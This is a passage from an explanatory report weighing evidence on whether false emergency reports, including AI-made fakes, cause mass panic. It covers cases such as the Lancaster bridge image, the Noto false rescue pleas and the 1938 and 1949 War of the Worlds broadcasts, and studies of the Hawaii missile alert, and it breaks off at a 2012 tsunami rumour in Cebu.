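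Eleven people died in a crush before a concert by The Who in Cincinnati in 1979. About 8,000 were waiting outside a building whose designers had not planned for so many at once. When the doors opened, around 25 fell. Those nearby formed a human cordon to protect them, but the pressure from behind was too great. At Hillsborough, police opened the gates to relieve a bottleneck at the turnstiles and directed fans into pens that were already too full. Nobody in either crowd was running from danger when the crush began.

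Older textbooks blamed panic for the 492 deaths in the 1942 fire at the Cocoanut Grove nightclub in Boston. The psychologists Jerome Chertkoff and Russell Kushigian examined the fire in depth and blamed physical obstructions instead. Quarantelli and Dynes add that many victims suffocated before they could have realised they were in danger, though they accept that some people panicked.

The 2001 disaster at a football stadium in Accra, Ghana, is harder to explain without fear. Police fired tear gas into a crowd of about 30,000, most of the exits were locked, and at least 126 people died. Clarke objects that calling this a panic shifts blame from the police and the locked gates to the victims. He is right about the blame, but that doesn't settle how people behaved. The crowd fled, and the only Accra survivor whom Drury and colleagues interviewed did not describe strong unity in the crowd. It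 took both the flight and the locked exits to cause the deaths. In a packed place with too few ways out, a frightened crowd can kill people even if nobody loses self-control.

### Whether panic is rare only by definition

The strict definition excludes most of what the public calls panic, so critics can fairly ask whether the sociologists found that panic was rare or defined it so narrowly that almost nothing qualified. Mawson lends this criticism some support by calling it arbitrary to label any particular instance of flight as panic, and Quarantelli himself eventually joined the colleagues who wanted to drop the term.

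Much of the evidence, however, doesn't depend on how panic is defined. Researchers recorded how many people left, how long they waited, whom they went with and whether they helped anyone. If fear spread through crowds as Le Bon and McDougall believed, those results would have been different. The objection about definitions is stronger against the reassurance people take from the slogan "people don't panic", because flight that doesn't meet the strict definition can still block roads, as it did in Kerala in 2018.

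### What survivors can and cannot tell

Survivors have reasons to remember people's behaviour as better than it was. Few people want to admit climbing over somebody, and those who did so are unlikely to answer a newspaper advertisement for interviewees. Only one of the 21 people in Drury's study admitted acting selfishly. The dead, who may have met the worst behaviour, cannot be interviewed. *Emergencies inspire crowd cooperation, not panic* (BPS Research Digest, 2009) also notes that some of the events had happened more than two decades earlier.

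Drury and colleagues reply that their interviewees were readier to report other people's help than their own, which boasters would not do. Nobody has much reason to invent queuing or saying "please", which carry little moral weight, and reports of such orderliness followed the same pattern as reports of help. Drury and colleagues still accept that interviews are better at showing what survivors perceived, and wanted to say, than what happened. NIST's random sample addresses the bias from relying on volunteers, but it also relies on memory. The death counts from the lower floors of the towers don't depend on memory, so they are some of the strongest evidence in this literature.

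About half of Drury's interviewees said there had been "mass panic". Drury and his colleagues argue that these people were probably using a stock phrase for fear, because all of them also described people helping others and most described orderly behaviour. Clarke found the same habit among survivors of an American Airlines jet that crashed on landing at Little Rock, Arkansas, in 1999. One man said "panic set in", then described helping to force open an exit and letting a flight attendant and six to eight others out before him. The explanation is plausible, but it relies on the survivors' descriptions of what people did while discounting their own use of the word "panic".

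### What to expect from a convincing false alarm

Judging by this research, most people who receive a frightening false report at home would probably doubt it, ring their relatives and stay where they are. Some would leave, mainly with their households and towards family or friends, and visitors would leave sooner than residents. The danger would be greatest in a packed, unfamiliar place where people believed the way out was about to close.

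The theories differ on how someone would react to seeing an alarming video alone. Mawson would expect them to want to reach family, perhaps by phoning or driving across town. Drury's account depends on people seeing that they share a fate, and someone alone has no crowd to share it with. A warning to a whole city might create that feeling among neighbours, but interviews with survivors of fires and shipwrecks cannot show whether it would.

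Almost all the evidence comes from real dangers. Two of Drury's 11 emergencies were evacuations of office towers, in London in 2001 and Frankfurt in 2002, where people feared aircraft attacks that never came. He interviewed only three people from these evacuations, one of whom reported strong unity, and three is too few to support any conclusion. In a fire, people can also see smoke and know when they have got away from it. Someone who hears a false report of radiation has no such signs. People might therefore be slower to act on the report, or they might stay frightened for longer because they can't tell that they are safe.

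## The case that fakes do their damage without panic

Some officials and researchers think a false claim can do serious harm even if few people believe it and nobody panics. It may only have to reach a railway controller who must stop trains until someone has checked a bridge, or a rescue crew that drives to an empty address. Evidence that crowds rarely panic doesn't count against this view, because most of the people involved are doing their jobs and are in no danger.

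A different weakness of this view is that its supporters often assert the harm without measuring it. Officials commonly say that falsehoods "hampered" or "complicated" their work, but few publish figures.

### Work diverted by pictures and pleas

On the night of 3 December 2025, a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook Lancashire, in north-west England. Nobody reported any damage, but a fake picture on social media showed Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster badly damaged. Network Rail, which runs Britain's tracks, learned of the picture at 00:30, stopped trains over the bridge and sent staff to inspect it. The line fully reopened at about 02:00, according to Toase and O'Neill's BBC report, *Trains cancelled over fake bridge collapse image*. The closure delayed 32 passenger and freight services, some as far away as Scotland. Many of these trains were stuck behind others that had stopped at the bridge.

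The disruption was real but small. Network Rail's figure was for delays, not cancellations, despite the BBC's headline. The railway expert Tony Miles told the BBC that very few passengers would have noticed, because most trains at that hour were freight or sleeper services, and sleepers run slowly enough to make up lost time. He thought the bigger problem was mobilising an inspection team, which could disrupt the team's work for days. Nobody has published the financial cost.

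AI's part in the incident is uncertain. *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025), by the law firm CMS, noted that the picture's origin remained unverified. A BBC journalist had put it through a chatbot, which pointed to spots that might have been altered, but chatbots are unreliable at detecting altered images. The OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Bridge Collapse Image Disrupts UK Rail Services* (2025) nevertheless classed the event as an AI incident and attributed the disruption directly to the use of AI.

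Even if AI made the picture, the hoax didn't depend on AI. Lord Hendy, the rail minister, told Parliament that Network Rail had treated the image like any other unconfirmed report, "such as a call from a member of the public" (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Railways*, 2025). AI may still have made a hoax more likely, because someone who would never have rung the railway with a lie could produce a picture in moments.

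Network Rail also didn't need to believe the picture to stop the trains. Stopping them for an hour and a half does far less harm than running one onto a broken bridge, so a careful controller will do it even if the picture is probably fake. Teaching the public to spot fakes might have kept the picture from spreading, but it would have done little to keep the trains running that night. Faster checking would have helped more. Hendy said that Network Rail compares such reports with cameras, sensors on structures and drivers' accounts while staff are on their way to the site.

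Rescue crews have to make the same choice when lives may depend on it. After an earthquake struck Japan's Noto Peninsula on 1 January 2024, a 25-year-old man living near Tokyo allegedly posted about a dozen messages on X saying his family was trapped under a collapsed house. A reader outside the region alerted the city of Wajima, and police went to the address but found no collapsed house and nobody hurt. The Japan Times (2024) reported that he admitted the allegations after his arrest that July and said he had wanted a lot of responses.

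There is also a count of false pleas, which matters because one wasted trip could be a freak event. Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT) ran software that pulled disaster reports from a tenth of all Japanese-language posts on X. The *2024 White Paper on Information and Communications in Japan*, from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, compares the figures for the first 24 hours of the Noto earthquake with those for the 2016 earthquakes in Kumamoto, in the south-west.

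| | Kumamoto, 2016 | Noto, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster reports in the sample | 19,095 | 16,739 |
| Requests for rescue among them | 573 | 1,091 |
| Requests that researchers judged false | 1 | 104 |
| False share of requests | 0.2% | 9.5% |

If the sample was representative, X carried roughly a thousand false requests in the first day after the Noto earthquake. The researchers identified false requests by signs such as addresses that don't exist, and the ministry warns that some of their judgements may be wrong. They could have missed a false request that gave a real address, or counted a genuine one as false because its address was mistyped. But such errors are unlikely to explain a rise from one to 104.

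X reported a much larger figure to the ministry, about 21,000 posts containing false or misleading information about rescue requests. That figure may include many copies of the same request. Yuya Shibuya of the University of Tokyo found that users reposted rescue requests word for word, apparently to gain views, and estimated that about 90% of the accounts doing so belonged to people who didn't normally use Japanese.

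The number of crews these posts diverted is unknown. The ministry interviewed 57 organisations and surveyed 1,092 individuals for its *Survey Results on Digital Utilization Trends in the 2024 Noto Peninsula Earthquake* (2025). In some of the worst-hit areas, false posts had led to calls for help, and teams had gone out and found nobody to rescue, but the published summary gives no total. About 5% of residents said that uncertain information had caused them actual damage or inconvenience, compared with 32.6% of people staying in the area temporarily. Those figures include both trivial and serious harm. The gap may be because visitors had fewer neighbours to check with.

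Anyone could have typed the false pleas without AI. A NICT representative, quoted in Nippon.com's *False Information Common in X Posts About Noto Peninsula Earthquake*, said more people were copying or inventing content to gain views. Generative AI became widely available between the two earthquakes, but X also began sharing advertising revenue with its users in 2023, so the rise is poor evidence of AI's effect.

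Fake pleas appeared again after a magnitude 7.1 earthquake hit Kumamoto on 28 July 2026. The Korean news article *외국인이 폭발물 설치했다"⋯日 구마모토 강진에 '가짜뉴스' 확산* (설, 2026), citing the broadcaster NHK, reports that a post from someone claiming to be buried alive drew more than 300,000 views and gave an address that did not exist. AI was clearly involved this time. One YouTube video, made with AI to look like a broadcaster's news report about an explosion at a shopping mall, had tens of thousands of views. The explosion itself was real and killed seven people. Officials warned that falsehoods could seriously disrupt rescue work, but this was a prediction, not a measure of actual disruption.

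AI also helped survivors of that earthquake find reliable information. Jiji Press' *Generative AI Aiding Quake Relief in Kumamoto* (2026) reports that Misato Kaetsu, an evacuee, used AI on a smartphone to build an online board showing which shops had reopened and where to find food. The board went live within hours of Kaetsu having the idea, and more than 160,000 people had used it by early August.

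The claim that AI fakes slow recovery is even less well documented for Fannin County, Georgia, which flooded in November 2026. Rescuers carried out 97 water rescues and nobody died (FOX 5 Atlanta, *Fannin County reports zero fatalities after 97 water rescues following floods*, 2026). Days later the county's emergency agency warned that fabricated images and false reports made with AI were complicating the recovery (The Atlanta Focal, *Fannin County Officials Warn of AI-Driven Misinformation During Catastrophic Flood Recovery*, 2026). Officials also had to rebut claims about the flood's cause (Lupiani, *North Georgia flooding*, 2026).

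The agency is in a good position to know how its staff spent their time, but neither its warning nor the news reports include a count of hours lost, crews misdirected or residents misled. The rescue figures don't measure that harm either, because the warning was about the recovery. Some of the content, such as the fabricated images, may have needed AI, but a false story about why a river rose did not.

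### Threats to relief workers and refusals of help

Hurricane Helene killed more than 230 people across the south-eastern United States in late September 2024. In Rutherford County, North Carolina, emergency operators received more than 500 missing-person requests within hours, according to *After the Flood Came the Lies* (Long, 2026). Officials there soon had to deal with false stories as well, the best known being that the government meant to seize Chimney Rock, a damaged mountain town, for its lithium. More than 2.5 million people read an X post about a supposed meeting on taking over the town, but PolitiFact found no evidence for the meeting. The county's sheriff, Aaron Ellenburg, spent days refuting such claims, the NZ Herald reported.

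Then the stories began to affect relief workers' safety. In October a caller told the county that a man with an assault rifle had talked about possibly harming FEMA employees near Chimney Rock and Lake Lure. Officers arrested the man. For a few days, FEMA moved some crews from door-to-door visits to fixed sites, so survivors had to travel to meet them.

A message circulating among federal staff said that National Guard troops had met trucks of armed militia who were "out hunting FEMA". The blogger apdillon, in *No, there aren't 'armed militias' hunting FEMA in western NC*, traced the report to a petrol station employee, who told an Army captain about one man's remarks. By the time the story had passed through several people, it described a militia instead of one man. The sheriff's office confirmed that there was only one suspect. Officials cut back relief partly because of this rumour, which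 did not need AI or social media to spread.

The original threat was real, however, and the false stories may have contributed to it. None of the available measures of those stories counts threats. The New York Times' *Antisemitism and Threats Directed at Officials Over Storm Response* reported that the research group ISD counted 33 posts on X with false claims about the flood response, which together had more than 160 million views. ISD also found threats and antisemitic abuse aimed at officials. People who view a post don't necessarily believe it, and one arrest is too few to establish how often belief leads to violence.

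False stories could also hurt survivors by discouraging them from asking for help. FEMA was still receiving new applications in East Tennessee nearly two months after the storm. Its spokesperson Rick Brewer told WUOT (2024), a local radio station, that staff wondered "What took you so long to get here?" Many residents had expressed distrust of the agency. But people apply late for other reasons, such as having no power or waiting for an insurer's decision. The station did not report how many stayed away because of something they had read.

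A rumour after the 2023 Maui fires was better suited to produce this effect. It claimed that FEMA would seize the homes of people who applied for emergency aid. Grist's *Extreme Weather Is Creating A Perfect Storm Of Misinformation* (2026) notes that this revived painful memories of colonisation among Native Hawaiians. Someone who believed it would have had a sensible reason to refuse money they needed. To test whether the rumour deterred people, researchers could count the eligible households that never applied and compare the figure with similar disasters where no such rumour spread.

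AI played a minor part in the Helene falsehoods. An AI-made picture of a crying child circulated widely, but the claims about land and lithium were ordinary text. Some falsehoods had prominent backers who could reach a national audience without AI. Donald Trump, then running for president, claimed the government was withholding aid from Republican victims, according to ABC News' *After the deluge, the lies*.

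### Rumours that led to killings

False claims can also lead people to kill, as they did in India. WhatsApp messages in 2017 and 2018 warned parents that gangs of child kidnappers were in their district, and crowds attacked strangers they took for the kidnappers. IndiaSpend, a data-journalism organisation, used press reports to count 69 attacks and 33 deaths between January 2017 and early July 2018. The total is approximate, because press reports can miss attacks in remote places and a reporter may blame a rumour for an attack that had other causes, but few of the other harms in this debate have a count of deaths.

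The attack that drew the most attention took place on 1 July 2018 in Rainpada, a village in the western state of Maharashtra. A crowd beat five men to death after villagers became suspicious of them at a weekly market. The men belonged to a nomadic community that lives partly by begging. A few days earlier, a mob in the north-eastern state of Tripura had killed Sukanta Chakraborty, whom the local authorities had hired to travel between villages with a loudspeaker and tell people the kidnapping rumours were false.

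None of this required AI. One of the most widely shared videos seemed to show men on a motorcycle snatching a child from the street. It came from a child-safety film made in Karachi, Pakistan, but someone had cut the ending, in which the men return the child. Because the footage was real and showed actors, software that looks for AI-made images would not have flagged it.

The false messages can't be the whole explanation, since hundreds of millions of Indians used WhatsApp and very few joined a mob. *WhatsApp Vigilantes*, a 2019 report on the violence by Shakuntala Banaji and Ram Bhat of the London School of Economics, puts more weight on prejudice against minorities and outsiders than on users' ignorance of technology. Many victims were strangers, poor or from marginal groups, which fits that account. But the prejudice existed before 2017, so the messages probably influenced when crowds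 attacked and whom they suspected.

It is arguable whether these killings count as panic. The attackers may have been afraid for their children, and they certainly disregarded the people they beat. But a crowd that chases down a stranger who poses no immediate threat isn't protecting itself, as the strict definition of panic requires. It looks more like a crowd carrying out a punishment. Even if the killings do count as panic, they were not mass panic, because a typical attack involved a few hundred people at most, while millions of others received similar warnings and stayed at home.

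After the Great Kantō Earthquake of 1923, false stories that Koreans were committing crimes spread through Tokyo and Yokohama, and vigilantes, police and soldiers killed Koreans in numbers that most historians put in the thousands. The journalist Hori Jun discusses the massacre in his 2025 book *Disaster and Disinformation* and argues that the same mixture of fear and rumour remains dangerous. After the 2026 Kumamoto earthquake, a similar rumour claimed that foreigners had planted explosives at the mall. Neither 설 nor Jiji Press mentions any resulting attack on foreigners.

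### A few minutes on the stock market

On the morning of 22 May 2023, a picture spread on Twitter that appeared to show black smoke rising beside the Pentagon. Accounts with blue verification ticks shared it, including one posing as the news company Bloomberg. There had been no explosion. The fence and the front of the building had the warped details typical of AI images at the time, and specialists who examined the picture thought AI had probably made it.

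According to CNN, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by about 80 points between 10:06 and 10:10 a.m. and had recovered by 10:13. The broader S&P 500 went from a gain of 0.02% to a loss of 0.15% in three minutes and was positive again by 10:11. Other news organisations put its fall at nearer 0.3%. The local fire department publicly denied the explosion at 10:27, after prices had recovered.

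This dip is the best-measured harm from an apparently AI-made emergency picture, but it was tiny. Shares often move by a fifth of a percent for no clear reason, so only the timing links the dip to the picture. Headlines that multiply such a dip by the value of the whole market exaggerate the loss, because most shareholders didn't sell. Prices recovered within a few minutes, and those who sold at the bottom lost money to those who bought from them.

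A written message with no picture had already moved the stock market more. In April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. The S&P 500 dropped by nearly 1% and recovered within minutes. Traders had much better reason to trust the Associated Press than an unfamiliar account with a blue tick, and the difference between the two dips suggests that they cared more about the source than about whether there was a picture. Two events can't prove that, since market conditions and the news itself also differed.

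### Whether false alarms weaken later warnings

A fake that does no harm on the day could still cause deaths later if it leads people to ignore warnings. Disaster researchers call this the false-alarm effect, in which people respond less to warnings after earlier ones have proved wrong. American tornado warnings are a good place to look for it, because forecasters issue them often and roughly three in four are false alarms.

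The main evidence for the effect is *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, a 2009 paper by the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter. They compared tornadoes that struck the United States between 1986 and 2004, allowing for other influences on casualties. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of past warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation rise in the false-alarm ratio, a fairly ordinary difference between places, was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

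If the effect is that large, false alarms are deadly. But Simmons and Sutter measured casualties and did not observe whether anyone ignored a warning. Places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes more dangerous, and any difference the model missed would show up as a false-alarm effect.

Joseph Trainor and colleagues looked at behaviour more directly in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015). They interviewed people who had been under a tornado warning and found that those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action, which supports Simmons and Sutter. But residents' impressions of how often warnings were false had no relation to the real rate, so it isn't clear how the false alarms could have influenced them.

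JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto found the opposite in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), a survey of 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States. Neither a county's actual false-alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people would take protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. Some respondents may have said they would shelter when they wouldn't, which could hide a real effect. The south-east also has many deadly tornadoes at night, and people who have seen the damage may tolerate a lot of false alarms.

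An experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), suggests that the effect may be real but modest. Participants repeatedly decided whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that was sometimes wrong. More false alarms made them trust and follow the advice less, but slightly lowering the false alarm rate did not significantly change their decisions. Their decisions improved when the advice included the probability of freezing. Mistakes led only to losses in a game, not injuries, so the experiment is better evidence that the effect exists than of how strong it is in a real storm.

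After the false missile alert in Hawaii in 2018, some residents told University of Georgia researchers that they no longer trusted their local government to handle emergencies. They also said they would be more likely to trust a future tsunami warning than a future missile warning. Sarah DeYoung, who led the study, noted that false alarms generally don't make people disregard later warnings. Her respondents seem to have lost more confidence in missile warnings than in warnings as a whole.

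None of these studies involved AI fakes, so their results may not carry over. A forecaster's false alarm is an error by the same office that will issue the next warning, but a stranger's fake video gives people no reason to trust the weather service less. If Hawaii is a guide, people who learn that a video was fake should become more suspicious of videos on social media but keep trusting their phone alerts. That suspicion could even help, provided they have an official source to turn to. A fake alert that imitates an official one is more worrying, because people may blame the official system for it.

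### When true reports look fake

In 2018, the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron described a different way that trust can be lost. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on a real recording can dismiss it as a fake. Chesney and Citron called this the liar's dividend. In an emergency, a company might dismiss real pictures of a chemical leak in the same way, or a government might dismiss real footage of people it had failed to rescue.

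The strongest evidence for this case comes from politics. In five survey experiments, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno showed more than 15,000 American adults reports of real political scandals, followed by invented responses from the politicians. Politicians who falsely called the story misinformation kept more support than those who apologised or stayed silent. These false claims worked against written reports but were largely ineffective against video, and they didn't reduce general trust in the media.

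The result for video matters most here, since fear of the liar's dividend is mainly about fake video. But the experiments took place before today's video generators became common, so viewers may now be more willing to accept that a real clip is fake. The experiments also concern a politician's reputation. A resident who wrongly dismisses footage of an approaching flood has much more to lose than a voter does, so they might check more carefully.

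Some evidence suggests that people increasingly doubt information in emergencies. A study group at Japan's communications ministry analysed 1,800 YouTube comments posted after earthquakes. In three earthquakes between 2016 and 2019, 3.89% of comments expressed doubt about information or pointed to possible falsehoods, and the share after more recent earthquakes was about 1.7 times as high, according to 日本時事新聞's *地震後の投稿に「本物？」と疑うコメント1.7倍 10年前と比べ 総務省検討会が災害時リテラシー調査* (2026). That is roughly 6.6%. If each period supplied half the comments, the number rose from about 35 to 60, which is more than chance alone would usually produce. The increase could still reflect which videos the researchers chose.

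The increase doesn't establish that fakes are doing harm. More than nine in ten comments still expressed no doubt, and people who comment may be unusually suspicious or unusually keen to seem clever. Doubt is also the right response to a fake. Questioning a fake rescue plea may save a crew a wasted journey, though questioning a real one may delay help for someone under a collapsed house. To tell which kind of doubt is becoming more common, researchers would have to check how many of the doubted posts were true.

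## What people did when told of emergencies that were not real

Past false alarms are better evidence than research on fires and bombings of how people would respond to a danger that doesn't exist, because large numbers of people received a believable warning and some of them acted on it. None of the cases here involved AI, but they help show whether believing a false warning leads to uncontrolled mass action, which is the step missing from the panic argument.

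The evidence varies greatly in quality. Researchers questioned people within days of some alarms, but other episodes are known mainly from newspaper reports, and newspapers badly exaggerated how many people fled after Sweden's fictitious nuclear accident.

### Martians in New Jersey, 1938

On 30 October 1938 the CBS radio network broadcast a play based on H. G. Wells's novel *The War of the Worlds*, directed by and starring Orson Welles. It began as an evening of dance music, which announcers interrupted with bulletins about explosions on Mars and then about Martians landing in New Jersey. CBS announced four times during the hour that this was a drama, according to *"Jitterbugs" and "Crack-pots"* (Potter 2003), an article for the US National Archives. But surveys found that 40% to 50% of listeners had tuned in late, many of them from a more popular programme.

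*The Halloween myth of the War of the Worlds panic* (BBC, 2011), by W. Joseph Campbell of American University, quotes the New York Times headline "Radio Listeners in Panic, Taking War Drama as Fact". Some listeners were alarmed by the War of the Worlds broadcast. By one estimate, New York's police headquarters took more than 2,000 calls in 15 minutes, and the city manager of Trenton, New Jersey, complained that the broadcast had crippled police communications for about three hours. Most of these callers were milling, trying to find out whether the story was true, but in Trenton their calls could have kept someone with a real emergency from getting through.

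The event owes much of its reputation to Hadley Cantril, a Princeton psychologist who published *The Invasion from Mars* in 1940. According to Time's *Radio*, he estimated that six million people heard the play, 1.7 million took it for news and 1.2 million were frightened, which means four in five listeners were not. Time also reported that 80% of listeners in the South and 72% in the Midwest were scared. If Cantril's figures are right, those percentages can't describe the whole audience. They probably refer to people who believed the play was news, since 1.2 million is about 70% of 1.7 million.

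After the 1938 radio broadcast of The War of the Worlds, Cantril's team interviewed 135 people, 100 of them chosen because they were known to have been upset, so the interviews can show what the fear was like but not how common it was. One student, driving back to college after a date, heard that invaders had landed near Princeton. He turned round to rescue his girlfriend and drove dangerously fast, covering 45 miles in 35 minutes. He was frightened, but he was heading towards someone he cared about, as Mawson's theory of attachment would predict.

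Nobody knows how many people were listening. Potter repeats an estimate of nine to twelve million. According to the Library of Congress (2016), the C. E. Hooper ratings company telephoned 5,000 households that evening and found only about 2% tuned in, most of whom knew the play was fiction. Two per cent of the 130 million Americans at the time would be 2.6 million, less than half of Cantril's figure, but this is a rough calculation because the survey missed homes without telephones.

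CBS ran its own survey. Frank Stanton, a researcher at the network, drafted the questions on the night of the broadcast, and interviewers started the next morning (Pooley and Socolow, 2013, *Checking Up on The Invasion from Mars*). Stanton later recalled that most people hadn't heard the play and that those who had took it as a prank (quoted in Poynter's *Threatened by radio, newspapers exaggerated 'War of the Worlds' panic*). His recollection calls for some caution, because he expected critics to accuse CBS of stirring up the population. Newspapers, which were losing their audience to radio, had the opposite interest, and Campbell argues that the story gave them an exceptional chance to censure it.

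The closest thing to a count of people who fled comes from letters the public sent to Welles, CBS and the FCC. The writer A. Brad Schwartz read 1,974 of them. Six described fleeing their homes because of the broadcast, and at least 13 more said they had been ready to, according to Reason's *Fake News and False Memories*. Drawing on this and other research, *When Historians Traffic in Fake News* (Pooley and Socolow, 2018) estimates that fewer than 50 people fled outside, even on a generous reading.

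That figure may be too low. If listeners who fled were no more likely to write than anyone else, six letters in 1,974 would imply that several thousand people fled, from an audience of 2.6 million. Frightened people probably were more likely to write, which would lower the estimate, though embarrassment may have kept some from writing. On either estimate, only a tiny share of the audience fled, and Campbell found that newspapers reported no deaths or serious injuries.

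Many frightened listeners looked out of the window, tried another station or consulted the programme listings. Herta Herzog, who interviewed listeners for the Princeton project, called this "checking up". Disaster researchers would now call much of this behaviour "milling". Cantril's book made checking up a central finding and linked doing it successfully to education. Pooley and Socolow write that the book gave Herzog little credit.

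### Radio Quito and a Georgian television channel

On 12 February 1949 Radio Quito, in the capital of Ecuador, broadcast its own version of *The War of the Worlds*. An announcer broke into a music programme to report that a ball of smoke and fire had descended on Latacunga, a town a few hours away (Radio Ambulante's *The Extraterrestrials* recreates the broadcast). In the story, the Martians then reached Cotocollao, just north of the capital. Time reported that people rushed half-dressed into the streets, but nobody counted them.

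The station then pleaded that the story was fiction, and a crowd attacked the building it shared with the newspaper El Comercio and set it on fire. The army used tanks and tear gas to restore order. The Associated Press reported at least six deaths, 15 injuries and more than $350,000 in damage (*Ecuador Mob Kills 6 After Radio Fright*, Herald-Journal, 1949). Radiolab's *Could It Happen Again? (And Again?)* gives at least seven deaths, while Time reported 15, possibly confusing the dead with the injured.

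The deaths in Quito followed the correction of the fake broadcast, when people who had been afraid became furious with those who had frightened them. Writers often cite the case as proof that a fake broadcast can cause a deadly panic, but the attackers were not protecting themselves from anything, so this was a riot and not panic in the strict sense. Wyss (2021), in *'War of the Worlds' 1949 radio play remake had deadly results*, adds that the security forces refused or were unable to help the broadcasters, which may have made the toll worse.

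The earlier rush into the streets could have been panic, but the evidence is thin. There is no known survey of listeners, and some of the memory of the night comes from Leonardo Páez, who was not a neutral witness. He was the station's artistic director, had put the play on air and faced an indictment for it. *Los restos de la memoria* (Rodrigo-Mendizábal, 2021), a scholarly article on how the broadcast is remembered, centres on his novel.

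On the evening of 13 March 2010 the Georgian television channel Imedi showed about half an hour of simulated news in which Russian forces advanced on the capital, Tbilisi, and President Mikheil Saakashvili was dead. An invasion was plausible, since Russia had invaded Georgia in August 2008. The presenter introduced the broadcast as a picture of what might happen, but no label stayed on the screen for people who tuned in later. News agencies reported overloaded mobile networks, a surge of calls to the emergency services and people hurrying out of their homes.

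These reports describe widespread alarm, but they came from journalists and officials, and nobody seems to have surveyed the audience. As in Quito, people were angry when they learned the truth. Protesters gathered outside the station that night but, unlike the crowd in Quito, did not burn it down. The channel apologised.

### Thirty-eight minutes in Hawaii

The best-studied false alarm began at 8:07 a.m. on Saturday 13 January 2018, when phones, televisions and radios across Hawaii carried a ballistic missile warning that ended "This is not a drill." A state warning officer had sent it during an exercise, believing the attack was real. Senator Brian Schatz said the mistake affected more than 1.5 million people (quoted in Maui Now's *FCC*), roughly everyone in the state, although some residents never received the message.

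The timeline below combines *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018), an FCC investigator's account, with the Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Alerting* (2018).

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:07 | The false alert goes out |
| 8:10 | The state agency and the US military's Pacific Command confirm to each other that there has been no launch |
| 8:12 | The agency stops the alert from repeating, which sends no message to people who already have it |
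| 8:19 | Tulsi Gabbard, a member of Congress for Hawaii, posts on Twitter that the alarm is false |
| 8:20 | The agency posts a denial on Facebook and Twitter |
| 8:24 | Governor David Ige shares the denial, having been delayed because he did not know his Twitter password |
| 8:45 | A correction reaches phones, television and radio |

A real missile would have arrived within 12 to 15 minutes of the alert, so the first public denials came at about the time people expected it to hit. People who relied on phone alerts waited another 25 minutes for the correction. Many tried to call the agency, but its lines became congested and some calls did not get through.

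*Death was not in the agenda for the day* (DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues, 2019) reports the University of Georgia survey in which most respondents looked for more information instead of sheltering at once. Some described fatalism while they waited, or symptoms of traumatic stress afterwards. The researchers recruited volunteers through social media and email, so people who felt strongly about the alert may have been more likely to take part. This method probably also exaggerated the role of social media, including in the finding that 16% of respondents reported seeing and sharing Gabbard's post.

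In *The Hawaii nuclear alert* (2018), a conference paper, Andrew Gissing and Ashley Avci of the research company Risk Frontiers coded what 207 people had told journalists. Their results at first seem to contradict DeYoung's, because 136 people described taking some protective action and an estimated 64 may not have tried to check the warning.

The difference is smaller than it looks, because Gissing and Avci counted phoning or texting others, packing and gathering the family as protective action. Only 43 people said they had tried to shelter in the building they were in, 15 had tried to go elsewhere for shelter and 12 had left an open space, which makes at most 70 people, or about a third. Some people may also have checked the warning but not mentioned it to a reporter who wanted to hear about their fear.

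Fear was the most common emotion in those interviews. Fifty-one people described themselves as fearful, 21 as panicked and 13 as calm. Twenty-five had seen others running, but it is hard to say whether that was panic, because the alert had told everyone to seek shelter immediately. Eighteen said they hadn't known what to do. Jennifer Trivedi of the Disaster Research Center began interviewing residents and visitors two days after the alert. She heard mostly about confusion, such as whether to fetch children or where to find a shelter. "Almost no one used the word 'panic,'" she said in the University of Delaware's *False-alarm lessons*.

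Two studies examined Twitter posts about Hawaii's false missile alert. For one, *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions* (Murthy, Krishna and colleagues, 2019), researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, sorted 14,530 original posts into themes. In the 38 minutes before officials corrected the alert, users tried to make sense of it, passed it on, asked whether it was real and expressed emotion. In the next 38 minutes they also blamed the authorities, complained that they hadn't known how to shelter and asked how they could trust another warning. The study doesn't show how common panic was, because it put "shock, fear, panic, or terror" in one category and gave no count for each theme. It also collected posts by keyword, so some of the writers were probably nowhere near Hawaii.

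The psychologists Nickolas Jones and Roxane Cohen Silver tracked the same people over time, analysing 1.2 million posts by 14,830 users who followed Hawaiian organisations. They measured how many posts contained words such as "afraid" or "worried". The share was usually about 3% and rose to about 8% on the day of the false missile alert, as Warren (2019) reports in *Hawaiian tweeters displayed heightened anxiety for days after false missile alert*. It took two days to return to a stable level. Users who had expressed no anxiety in the preceding weeks took 41 hours to settle, compared with 23 hours for those who had expressed some.

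Anxiety kept rising until the correction at 8:45, even though Gabbard and the agency had said 25 minutes earlier that the alert was false. Some people were unsure whether to believe the denials, Silver said in UC Irvine's *Tweets show lingering fear after Hawaii's false missile alert*. Word counts are a crude measure of feeling, and Twitter users are not typical of the population. But the study compared users' posts with their own earlier ones, so it is good evidence that the alert itself caused the rise.

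The Hawaii studies are strong evidence of widespread fear but weak evidence of panic. The main gap is that no one drew a random sample, as NIST did after the World Trade Center attacks, or asked systematically whether people had pushed others aside to reach safety.

### False alarms that did make crowds run

At 11:49 a.m. on 6 February 2012, a magnitude 6.9 earthquake shook the central Philippines for about 30 seconds and killed at least 52 people on the island of Negros (Inquirer's *52 killed in Negros; tsunami alert triggers panic in Cebu* (2012)). A false rumour then spread that the sea was flooding the centre of Cebu City, on a neighbouring island, and large numbers of people there suddenly fled.

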